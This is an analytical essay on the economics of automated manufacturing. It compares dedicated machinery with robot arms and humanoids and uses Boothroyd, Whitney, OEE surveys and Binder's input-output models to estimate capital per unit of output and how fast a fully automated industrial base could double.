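Buffers take up space and capital. The Boothroyd Dewhurst tutorial compares its first machine, on which all the stations advance together, with one on which they can work independently. The first costs about $219,000. The second costs more than twice as much, but the software recommends it because it has less downtime and a slightly lower assembly cost. The assembly cost is lower because the second machine makes better use of the five people who insert the plate by hand. The first machine is better on output per unit of capital, the measure that matters for growth. Even with no downtime from faulty parts, the second could make only 25.5 assemblies a minute,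 about 21% more than the first.

Parallel lines are another way to contain a jam. Ten lines with a five-second cycle have the same nominal output as one line with a half-second cycle, but a jam stops only a tenth of production, and each line would run at 94% efficiency. This arrangement needs ten times as many stations, so it is worthwhile only if slow stations are much cheaper than fast ones. Adding a second line identical to the fast one does not raise efficiency, because both would still lose 37.5% of their time. It does help if products can cross between the lines to get around a stopped station, although tracing a bad part to the station that made it is then harder.

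Faster repairs would raise output without slowing the stations or adding buffers. If robots stationed along the line cleared each jam in five seconds instead of 30, efficiency would rise from 62.5% to 91% and output by 45%. The robots would have to be close to the jams. With stations half a metre apart, the line is 500 metres long, so 20 robots would each have to cover 25 metres. If a station costs $5,000 and a robot $100,000, the robots would add $2 million to a $5 million line. Capital would rise by 40%, almost as much as output, so k would fall only slightly. At $38,000 per robot (the target price for Optimus plus set-up), capital would rise by 15% and k would fall by about a fifth.

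There is some evidence that attendants cause much of the delay today. In *Analysis of Critical Factors for Automatic Measurement of OEE*, Hedman, Subramaniyan and Almström found that 90% of the stop time they could classify came from operators' supporting work rather than the automatic process. Robots that did this work promptly could recover some of that time. But clearing a jam means finding a bent or misplaced part inside a crowded machine, which is harder than most jobs humanoids do now.

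### What surveys of factories find

Manufacturers track these losses with overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which multiplies availability (the share of planned time in which a machine runs), performance (its actual speed as a share of its ideal speed) and quality (the share of good units). Consultants often describe 85% as world class. *Misconceptions Within the Use of Overall Equipment Effectiveness* (Bengtsson, Andersson and Ekström) traces that number to the ideal conditions of 90% availability, 95% performance and 99% quality set out by Seiichi Nakajima, who introduced the measure.

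Surveys find much lower values. *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää, Skoogh and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 51.5%, based on data from 98 Swedish companies between 2006 and 2012. An earlier Swedish survey by Ljungberg, cited by Bengtsson and colleagues, covered 23 machine systems and found 55%. *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry* cites another by Ingemansson, which found 40 to 60%. Hedman's team measured more than 800 machines at 23 companies in 2013 and 2014 and found an average of 65%, with 74% in food and drink and 59% in automated production of discrete items.

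The higher figure for food and drink, an industry with many fast dedicated lines, suggests that such lines need not stop more than other equipment. This evidence is weak because companies disagree about which losses to count. Bengtsson and colleagues warn against comparing OEE even between machines. Some surveys recorded performance above 100%, which means that the "ideal" cycle time was set too long.

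OEE usually leaves out hours when nobody planned to run the machine. A factory that schedules two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and achieves an OEE of 59% gets only 27% of the output its equipment could produce at full speed around the clock. Its actual capital per unit of output is therefore 3.7 times the full-load figure.

Losses of this kind change m only if they affect the two types of machine differently. If dedicated machines achieved 51.5% of their full-load output and robots lost no time, a full-load ratio of 10 would fall only to about 5. Small volumes can reduce m far more, as the screw example shows.

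### Boothroyd's comparison

In *Design for Assembly*, Geoffrey Boothroyd, an engineer at the University of Rhode Island, compared three ways of assembling a product with four main parts and 20 fasteners. Assembling it by hand cost 98 cents. Robots would cut that by 61%, to about 38 cents, at 200,000 products a year. Special-purpose machines would cut it by 86%, to about 14 cents, at 2.4 million a year. He chose volumes that suited each type of automation, so these savings are close to the best cases for both.

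His method draws on several variables:

- the number of parts, and how hard each is to orient and insert
- the production volume and the planned rate
- the wages of assembly workers and technicians
- the prices of feeders, workheads and the system that carries the product between stations
- the number of shifts and the time allowed for the equipment to pay for itself
- the share of faulty parts and the length of each stop

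The product's design can matter more than the choice of machine. When Boothroyd reduced the 24 parts to two that snap together, the cost of manual assembly fell by 92%, and automation could save only about another four cents. In the software tutorial, workers have to insert a round plate by hand because a feeder cannot detect which way its holes face. Each plate takes a worker 8.56 seconds, so keeping up with the machine takes five workers. Cropping the plate's edges lets a feeder orient it and cuts the cost of assembly on the cheaper machine by more than 90%.

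The volumes at which the choice changes depend on these assumptions. HKUST's course notes, *Design For Manufacturing/Assembly (DFM, DFA, DFMA)*, recommend manual assembly below 1,000 units a year, high-speed machines above a million, and possibly robots in between. *Product design decisions anticipate robotic assembly* (Boothroyd and Dewhurst, 1990) suggests multi-station systems above 150,000. In the tutorial, assembly switches from manual to automatic at 855,000 units over the product's life, or at 410,000 after the plate is redesigned.

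Whitney (2004), in *Economic Analysis of Assembly Systems*, gives a simpler model that makes the switch points easy to calculate. The assembly cost per product is

- by people: N × T × W / 3,600
- by robots: f × A × N × T / H + f × G × N / Q + w × N × T × W / 3,600
- by a dedicated machine: f × S × N / Q

N is the number of parts, T the seconds needed per part, W the hourly wage and Q the number of products a year. A is the price of a robot, G the price of the tooling for one part, S the price of a dedicated station, H the seconds the equipment works in a year and w the number of attendants per robot. f is the share of the equipment's price that the company charges to each year's production.

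Whitney's example has ten parts at five seconds each, stations at $50,000, tooling at $10,000 per part, a quarter of a worker per robot and f = 0.38. With those values, one shift of 2,000 hours, a wage of $30 an hour and an assumed $50,000 per robot, people are cheapest up to about 210,000 products a year, robots from there to about 640,000, and the dedicated machine above that. These thresholds ignore the need for whole numbers of workers and robots.

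### Replacing the wage with a robot's capital cost

Now suppose humanoids do all the work that people did. Each costs $100,000 installed, matches a person's pace and works 6,000 hours a year, or about 16 hours a day. At f = 0.38, that comes to $6.33 an hour, excluding power and repairs. The arms also work 6,000 hours a year.

All the costs are now for equipment, so f appears in every term and cancels out. The result no longer depends on interest rates or payback periods, and the comparison becomes one of k:

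- humanoids: 23 cents
- arms with humanoid attendants: 17 cents + $100,000 / Q
- dedicated machine: $500,000 / Q

Humanoids need the least capital up to about 1.7 million products a year, arms need the least from there to 2.3 million, and the dedicated machine needs the least above 2.3 million. Replacing the $30 wage therefore raises the volume that justifies a dedicated machine from 640,000 to 2.3 million products a year.

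Between humanoids and the dedicated machine alone, the number of parts cancels too. If P is the price of a humanoid, the dedicated machine needs less capital when

Q > (S / P) × (H / T)

A humanoid can insert H / T parts in a year, which is 4.32 million here. To match the humanoid's output per unit of capital, a station that costs half as much has to insert at least half as many parts a year as the humanoid could.

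| Who would otherwise do the work | Cost per hour | Dedicated machine is better above |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $30 | 460,000 a year |
| Humanoid at $100,000, half a person's pace | $6.33 | 1.1 million a year |
| Humanoid at $100,000, a person's pace | $6.33 | 2.2 million a year |
| Humanoid at $38,000, a person's pace | $2.41 | 5.7 million a year |

These thresholds depend on the dedicated machine's price, not its speed. With a five-second cycle, the machine could make 4.32 million products a year at 12 cents of capital per product, half the humanoids' figure. Whitney gives one to four seconds as typical for small fixed automation. At two seconds, the machine could make 10.8 million products a year and k at full load would fall to less than 5 cents, but it would still take 2.2 million products a year to justify buying it.

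In Whitney's model, the dedicated machine also needs no attendants. Adding a full-time humanoid to clear jams would raise the machine's cost by $100,000 and the threshold from 2.2 million to about 2.6 million.

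## From capital per unit of output to doubling time

Capital per unit of output, k, is easiest to relate to growth if output is measured in dollars of new capital per year instead of caps or screws. Then k is dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, so its unit is years.

### The growth formula

Let K be the value of all the equipment and buildings in the base. They produce K/k of new capital a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of that output, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year, K changes at the rate

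dK/dt = (s/k − δ) × K

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. The growth rate is therefore

g = s/k − δ

and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

The factories in the earlier example, which make $5 million of new equipment a year with $10 million of equipment, have a k of two years. If they reinvest everything and 10% of their equipment wears out each year, g is 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the base doubles in 1.7 years. If they reinvest only 60%, g falls to 0.2 and doubling takes 3.5 years. If better machinery halves k to one year and they reinvest everything, g rises to 0.9 and the base doubles in about nine months. Halving k more than doubles g because the same 10% of equipment wears out each year in both cases.

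The base shrinks if s/k is less than δ. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) derives a similar threshold for humanoids. It divides the number of robots that each robot builds per year by the share of robots that retire each year, then multiplies the result by a factor that lets productivity change as the population grows. The robot population can grow on its own only while this product is above 1. If each robot built half a robot a year and a fifth of them retired each year, the product would start at 2.5. The paper counts only humanoids and leaves out robot arms and specialised machines, so whatever a press contributes to building a robot counts as the robots' own productivity. Nobody yet has the data to estimate that productivity.

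### US manufacturing's capital and value added

Forethought estimates k from the US national accounts. Value added is an industry's output minus the materials, power and services it buys from others. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives

k = capital / value added = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's note gives both amounts in billions and inverts the ratio in its summary table. Other data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis confirm that the capital must be in trillions. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* (2024) puts all US nonresidential fixed assets at $53.4 trillion in 2022, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion.

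Forethought treats the two years as a doubling time, ignoring compounding and wear. Compounding alone would shorten it to 1.4 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives typical wear of 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures, or about 9% for an even mix. Including both compounding and wear gives 1.8 years, so the two omissions largely cancel.

This method assumes the machinery that US manufacturers own, including their presses, bottling lines and chemical reactors. It leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply them, so the result holds for a whole industrial base only if those suppliers have a similar k. Electricity does not. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the present US grid at about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output. Manufacturing also includes food and medicines, and an industrial base used mainly to copy itself would make very little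 of either.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time to about one year. Building factories takes time, and robots add to the cost, but it expects running factories around the clock to offset the cost of the robots. The largest adjustment is for better management by AI, which it thinks could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. It multiplies a twofold gain from more productive workers by a threefold gain from better-run firms, then lowers the resulting factor of six because new factories are hard to build quickly.

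The evidence for such a large gain is thin. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that a US manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. It assumes better management could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. On those numbers, the gain would be closer to 15% than 100%, and most of the improvement on two years would have to come from longer running hours.

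### A humanoid that pays for itself

Forethought's second method starts with a single robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid that worked day and night would do three times as much, and Forethought doubles this again on the assumption that AI would direct it as well as the most productive people work. The robot then does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

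cost / value of yearly work = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years

or five months. Forethought lengthens this mainly because the $100,000 covers only a small charge for the factory that made the robot. A factory owner who spreads the building cost over ten years can charge each year's robots a tenth of it. If the number of robots doubles every year, however, the base has to build a whole new set of factories each year, and the charge rises tenfold. In general it rises by a factor of 10/T, where T is the doubling time in years.

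The effect depends on how much of the robot's price pays for factories. If all of it did, 240,000 × T would equal 100,000 × 10/T, which gives two years. If only a fifth did, the answer would be 1.1 years. Forethought settles on one to two years, then halves this because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of the robot's cost. The result is again about a year or less, though Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

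Both figures are for today's technology. Forethought expects robots and other machines to become cheaper as factories make more of them, and guesses that their number will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The falling cost lowers k in the formula. Forethought warns that a type of capital whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

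Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

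An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Ore is free, machines are the only form of capital, and 10% of them wear out each year.

- **Machine factories** hold $100 million of machines. They turn $50 million of steel a year into $100 million of new machines.
- **Steelworks** also hold $100 million of machines, and make the $50 million of steel.

Of the $100 million of new machines, $20 million replace worn-out ones. The other $80 million add 40% to the stock of $200 million, so g is 0.4. Counting only the machine factories would give a k of one year. Including the steelworks raises it to two years, because the factories need steel, and making that steel also takes machines.

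This growth rate also requires the right balance between the two industries. Suppose the machine factories held $120 million of the machines and the steelworks $80 million. The steelworks would make only $40 million of steel, enough for $80 million of new machines, and a third of the machine factories' capacity would stand idle. After replacing $20 million of worn-out machines, the economy would grow by only 30%. Too much steelmaking capacity slows growth in the same way. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate at the best balance, with both industries growing equally fast.

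Now suppose that robots costing $10 million in total do the work in both industries, and that the machine factories make them too. The stock becomes $210 million. After $21 million of replacements, $79 million is left for growth, and g falls slightly to 0.376. If the same robots cost $100 million, the stock would be $300 million and g would be 0.233.

With many industries, the balance for each product is

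output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

A computer finds the mix of industries that satisfies every balance with the same g. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of articles, does this for 398 US industries using 2017 tables. Other tables give the value of each industry's equipment and buildings, divided into about 60 types such as metalworking machinery and trucks. Binder adds two industries, one making robots and the other selling computing. He assumes that making robots takes a mixture of the inputs used to make machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and that robot makers need as much plant as car makers.

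### Binder's results

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, because it runs almost all year while a person works about 2,000 hours a year. A computer server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and replaces 130 workers. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because it depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

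The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Running hours | Free labour | Central case | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Existing shifts, no idle machines | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
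| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Longer hours raise growth because the same machines produce more and k falls throughout the base. Moving from present hours to round-the-clock staffing adds 0.23 to the growth rate in the central case. Making robots and computing free would add only another 0.06. Robot making accounts for 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

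A tenfold rise in cost has a larger effect, reducing growth with round-the-clock staffing from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthening the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. That is a fall in growth of more than 40%, which is hard to reconcile with Binder's statement in his article for AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate.

Calculated with free labour and less detailed tables, the US rate is 0.54, within the range for most other rich countries, which runs from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. All these rates are upper limits, because they assume that people consume nothing. Binder calculates that reinvesting half of output would give a doubling time of 20 months. Doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels would cut the central rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and adding construction delays would cut it to 0.59.

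All of this depends on full automation. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but he considers that a question about technology rather than economics.

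### A slow robot as an expensive worker

The capital in the US tables already includes dedicated machinery, such as bottlers' rotary fillers and car makers' presses, running at 2017 speeds. In Binder's model these machines keep running as before, and robots take over only the jobs that people did. A capper is twelve times as fast as a robot arm, but this does not slow growth in the model because robot arms do not replace cappers.

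The robots' speed still affects how many the base needs. If they work at 40% of human speed, it takes 2.5 of them to do the work of one that keeps up with people. At $30,000 each, that work requires $75,000 of robots instead of $30,000. In Binder's terms, each robot would replace 1.6 workers instead of four, and the robot capital per worker replaced would rise from $7,500 to about $18,800.

Binder does not give a growth rate, g, for robots that cost 2.5 times as much as in his central case, but we can estimate it from his central and tenfold cases. More expensive robots add to the capital the base needs, and 1/g rises roughly linearly with that capital. 1/g is 1.27 in the central case and 2.17 in the tenfold case. A multiple of 2.5 is a sixth of the way from one to ten, so 1/g is about 1.42 and g is about 0.71. The other estimates in the table use the same method.

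| Robot | Cost relative to central case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human speed | 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| $30,000, 40% of human speed | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.98 years |
| $30,000, 20% of human speed | 5 | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| $300,000, human speed | 10 | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Digit at $220,000, half human speed, 16 hours a day | 22 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |

A robot that worked at 40% of a person's speed would thus lengthen the doubling time by only about five weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that replacing a worker with robots and computing would cost about 8% of the present wage. Even two and a half times that cost would be only a fifth of the wage.

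The last row goes well beyond Binder's range and assumes that Digit could do every physical job, which it cannot. All the estimates also raise the cost of computing along with the cost of robots, as Binder's tenfold case does. Growth would fall by less if only the robot bodies were slow.

However, a slow robot is equivalent to an expensive worker only if the factory can add more robots. Sometimes there is room for just one, and an expensive machine has to wait for it. At BMW's Spartanburg plant, the welding station that Figure 02 served had a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. If a robot loaded at 40% of the required pace, loading would take 92.5 seconds and the cycle 139.5. The welding arms would then finish 40% fewer parts an hour, which raises their k as well as the robot's.

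In the worst case, slow robots would hold every machine in the base to 40% of its normal output. With wear of 9% a year, Binder's central growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.26, for a doubling time of 2.6 years. This is an extreme limit, since a power station or an automatic filling line rarely waits for manual work. A factory can also add a second loading fixture, so that one robot loads parts while the machine works on those another robot has loaded.

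The tables also do not separate presses from robot arms, recording only the dollar value of all the metalworking machinery an industry holds. Binder also has to give each detailed industry the average capital per dollar of output of the broader group it belongs to, and there are only about 70 such groups. His calculation therefore takes the present mix of general-purpose and dedicated machinery as given, and cannot show how a different mix would change growth. A base that had to replace its presses with robots would need more capital for the same output and would grow more slowly than he calculates.

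### The wage in the payback calculation

In Forethought's second method, the humanoid earns a human wage, but people earn that wage by working with machines. A press operator is worth $40,000 a year to an employer because the press makes parts far faster than the operator could by hand. A humanoid that blew light bulbs by hand, as glassblowers did in the 1890s, would produce a small fraction of what a machine operator now produces.

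About 13 million people worked in US manufacturing in 2022, so each had on average about $415,000 of plant and added about $200,000 of value. Forethought assumes that one robot does the work of six of them. If factories now run only one shift, the robot can use the same machines around the clock, so it needs only as much plant as two workers, or $830,000. If factories already run day and night, it needs as much as six workers, or $2.5 million. The plant therefore costs 8 to 25 times as much as the $100,000 robot.

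Six workers add $1.2 million of value a year. Dividing the cost of the robot and its plant by that amount gives a payback of between nine months and 2.2 years, compared with five months when the plant is left out. This is close to the range of the other estimates, as expected, because the calculation now includes the same presses and production lines.

Binder's figures show a similar difference. His $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, while the base as a whole takes 46 weeks to double. The robot's payback time excludes the cost of the machines it operates. Forethought's allowance for new factories covers only those that make robots, not those where the robots will work.

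An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* counted the machine tools directly and calculated that a machine shop run by people could copy itself in about a year. The engineer then shortened this to about five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller and assuming that most industrial processes would then run five times as fast. The engineer calls this analysis much cruder than Binder's, and the one-year estimate for a full-sized shop is much better supported than the five-week estimate.

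The wage is a better guide for the first robots, which can work in factories that already exist. At that stage the number of robots can grow much faster than the base. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for the US by supposing that investors put a share i of present yearly output Y into an automated sector that also reinvests everything it makes. After t years its capital is

K = (i × Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

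Binder finds that total output would double in about five years if investors diverted 13% of it to the automated sector, roughly the share the US now spends on physical capital. If they diverted only 0.1%, output would still double in about twelve years, because the automated sector would soon fund most of its own growth.

In his more detailed model, which follows 71 industries, the number of working robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years. Electricity output grows more slowly because power stations need so much capital. With round-the-clock running and no construction delays, it takes 2.4 years to double for the first time, another 1.4 years for the second and 1.1 for the third. By then the economy has nearly the best mix of industries and is growing close to its maximum rate.

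## How much of the industrial base the gap affects

The value of faster machines to a whole industrial base depends on how much of its capital handles, forms or assembles separate parts. A faster press reduces the capital needed for pressing, but not the capital needed to make the steel it presses or generate the electricity it uses.

### What industrial capital consists of

US manufacturing, mining and utilities together owned capital worth $11.4 trillion in 2023, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures reprinted by CEIC.

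| Industries | Capital, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas and water supply | 3,633 | 32% |
| Mines, oil wells and gas wells | 2,079 | 18% |
| Chemicals and oil refining | 1,926 | 17% |
| Metals, glass, cement and paper | 566 | 5% |
| Food, drink, plastics, printing, textiles, clothing and wood | 911 | 8% |
| Metal goods, machinery, electronics, vehicles, furniture and similar products | 2,275 | 20% |

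The last row contains the industries that mostly make products out of separate parts. The energy industries (electric power, gas distribution, oil and gas extraction, and refining) hold far more capital, about $5.5 trillion, or 48% of the total.

The 20% is a very rough measure of the capital that faster machines could affect, because it counts everything those industries own, including buildings, research and software. The bureau treats intellectual property as a fixed asset. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* lists $9.3 trillion of private nonresidential equipment at the end of 2024, about a third of the $27 trillion of private equipment and structures that *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts. If equipment made up the same share of the capital in the last row, that equipment would be only 7% of industrial capital.

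Investment figures lead to a similar estimate. US companies bought $37.2 billion of metalworking machinery in 2024, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. That was less than 1% of the $4.02 trillion of private nonresidential investment recorded in DBnomics' *Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type*. CEIC puts investment in general industrial equipment, including materials handling, at a yearly rate of $98.5 billion in late 2024, in 2017 prices. If both kinds of machinery lose 10 to 20% of their value a year, the stock is worth five to ten times the yearly purchases, or $0.7 to $1.4 trillion, which is 6 to 12% of industrial capital. The estimate includes pumps and compressors, which don't handle parts, and leaves out machines built for a single industry, such as packaging lines.

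Other corrections raise the share. Food, drink and plastics companies own many of the fastest dedicated machines, and adding the whole fifth row brings the share to 28%. Some of the buildings should also count, because dedicated machines save floor space. A reasonable middle value is 20%, but the data are consistent with anything from about 7% to 30%.

### The share formula

Let φ be the share of the base's capital that faster machines could affect, and let m again be the ratio between the capital that the slower and the faster kind of machine need for the same output. Replacing the slower kind with the faster changes the base's total capital to

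(1 − φ) + φ/m

of its former level. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If the base goes the other way and replaces the faster machines with the slower, its capital rises to

(1 − φ) + φ × m

of its former level.

| Change in capital per unit for the affected machines | φ = 10% | φ = 20% | φ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
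| A thousandth | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A tenth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Twice | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Five times | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Ten times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

If the affected machines account for 20% of present capital (φ = 20%), replacing them with machines that needed a tenth of the capital would reduce the total by 18%, and machines that needed a thousandth would reduce it by just under 20%. Replacing them with robots that needed ten times the capital would raise the total to 2.8 times its present level. The saving cannot exceed the capital that the affected machines take up now, but there is no such limit on the extra capital that worse machines could need.

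The affected share is small partly because manufacturers already use dedicated machines. In the base with 2.8 times the capital, robots would make up 2.0 of the 2.8, or 71%, and switching to dedicated machines would cut the total by 64%. Today's factories have already made most of that saving. Drexler's thousandfold advantage is relative to robots that build whole products, so it is a poor guide to how much today's factories could still gain.

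The effect on growth is even more lopsided. US manufacturing's k of 2.1 years, with wear of 9% a year, gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. Reducing k by 20% shortens this to 1.4 years. Multiplying k by 2.8 lengthens it to more than eight years, because over half of output then goes to replacing worn-out capital.

A tenfold penalty is slightly above the range measured for the four pairs of machines compared earlier, whose central ratios ran from 2 to 9. Ratios in that range would raise total capital to between 1.2 and 2.6 times its present level if robots took over every affected job. In practice, many machines in a machine shop are already programmable, and no robot arm can do the work of a large press. An established base would also have no reason to make such a switch. The penalty is a risk mainly for a young, isolated base that cannot yet keep dedicated machines busy.

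Binder's model shows the same asymmetry in oil and gas extraction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the capital that extraction needs per unit of output to represent the depletion of easy deposits. Doubling that requirement lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73 a year, and multiplying it by ten lowers the rate to 0.41. The share formula comes close to both results if oil and gas hold about 8% of the base's capital. With that share, the rate would rise only to about 0.86 even if extraction needed no capital.

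### Payback times by industry

In June 2026 Binder calculated payback times for individual industries, meaning how long an industry's existing capital would take to produce enough of its own product to build a second industry of the same size. The calculation includes indirect uses of the product. For machine tools, it counts the tools that machine-tool makers need and the tools their suppliers need to provide the extra steel and motors.

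Binder's payback time for machine tools is 0.079 years, or 29 days. The payback time also limits how fast an industry can grow. An industry growing at a rate g must add g times its present capacity each year, which takes a fraction g × τ of its output if its payback time is τ. That fraction cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 1/τ.

| Industry | Payback today, years | Payback with solar power, years | Growth ceiling today, per year | Growth ceiling with solar power, per year |
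|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 | 9.0 | 88.6 |
| Electricity | 0.082 | 1.57 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Material handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Maximum rate for the whole economy | | | 1.15 | 0.48 |

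The solar columns describe an economy that runs on electricity from today's large solar farms instead of on fossil fuels. Both versions assume full automation and round-the-clock staffing. They also leave out capital that exists only to serve human workers, so the maximum of 1.15 is higher than the 0.79 in Binder's earlier central case.

The slowest industry limits how fast the whole industrial base can grow, because every other industry needs its product. If machine-tool makers doubled their output every month while the electricity supply doubled once a year, the new tools would soon have no power.

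With today's energy supply, however, even the lowest ceiling is almost eight times the economy's maximum, because each payback time counts only what an industry needs of its own product. A machine-tool maker also needs buildings, steel and power, and expanding all of these together takes much longer than any single payback time suggests. With solar power, the ceiling for electricity is 0.64, only a third above the economy's maximum of 0.48, so electricity is the main constraint.

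These figures are consistent with the share formula on where specialisation matters. If every industry needed a tenth as many machine tools, the ceiling for machine tools would rise from 12.6 to about 126 a year, but the ceiling for solar electricity would stay near 0.64. If every industry needed ten times as many, the payback time for machine tools would rise to at least 0.79 years. Their ceiling would then be about 1.3 a year, close to the rate the whole economy can reach today, making them one of the tightest limits on growth.

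### Energy as the limiting industry

Binder also removed all energy inputs from the model. The maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortened the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. With energy removed, the industries that make capital goods, such as machine tools and steel, limit growth.

With wear of 9% a year, the share formula gives the same increase if energy accounts for about 22% of the capital the economy needs. Machines that handle, form or assemble parts are assumed to account for 20%, so making them free would help about as much as making energy free. Doing both would raise the growth rate to roughly 2 a year, for a doubling time of about four months.

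The source of energy matters more than any plausible improvement in machinery. Moving from fossil fuels to solar power lowers Binder's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 and lengthens the doubling time from seven months to about 17. If the machines that handle, form and assemble parts then needed half as much capital, the rate would rise only to about 0.54. An earlier part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* found a similar drop. Full electrification at projected 2030 costs lowered its central rate from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power.

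A fast-growing industrial base could run on fossil fuels at first, but not for long. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Solar power might become faster to reproduce. Most of the material in today's panels helps them survive outdoors for decades, but an industrial base that doubles every few months gains little from panels that last so long. Binder sketches a panel that lasts one year and is made of thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre and stapled to the ground. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After allowing for the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder finds that the energy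 supply could double in about 16 days.

Nobody has built such a system. It depends on a type of layered solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. If it worked, energy would no longer be the main limit, but the rest of Binder's economy would still hold growth to about 1.5 a year. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and computer chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. Many of the machines that make those products handle or form separate parts, so the choice between robots and dedicated machinery would matter more once energy was cheap.

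### What would enlarge the share

Faster growth makes φ larger. Suppose a country has $100 billion of solar farms that wear out at 4% a year, and panel factories need 50 cents of capital for each dollar of panels they make in a year. If the power supply grows by 2% a year, the country needs $6 billion of new panels annually and $3 billion of factories to make them. If the supply doubles every year, g is 0.69, and the country needs $73 billion of new panels annually and about $37 billion of factories. The factories' share of the combined capital rises from 3% to 27%.

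The same thing happens throughout a base that is copying itself. Machinery, vehicles, metal goods and electronics make up about 5% of US output now, but 36% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The factories that make them would therefore hold a much larger share of the base's capital than in the US figures. If that share doubled from 20% to 40% and machines made up half of those factories' capital, φ would be 20% even without counting buildings.

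The choice of energy technology also affects φ. Builders assemble a dam or a nuclear plant largely on site, whereas most of the work in a solar farm takes place in factories that make millions of identical cells and modules. Dedicated machines suit these long runs of standard parts. They also suit batteries, and robots if they are made by the million. An industrial base that built solar farms and batteries for its power supply would have more of its capital in fast production lines, so replacing those lines with robots would reduce its output per unit of capital more.

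Buildings limit how far φ can rise. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, structures make up about 49% of capital in the fastest-growing mix. Much of the equipment in the other half generates power, moves goods or processes materials. Factory-made building sections would move some construction work onto production lines, but the finished buildings would still be part of the base's capital.

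A factory that makes standard products can also depend heavily on chemistry and metallurgy. Forming and laminating the film takes only about 8% of the energy used to make Binder's thin solar panel, and most of the rest goes into producing the materials. In the complete system with batteries and a long power line, aluminium smelters account for about 30% of the energy penalty for building the factories.

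## Whether cheap robot labour favours simpler factories

Manufacturers bought much of their machinery to save on wages. These machines can be profitable even when they raise capital per unit of output, because they replace spending on wages with investment in equipment. If robot labour were cheap, manufacturers would have less reason to own such machinery, and industry might grow faster with simpler factories and more robots.

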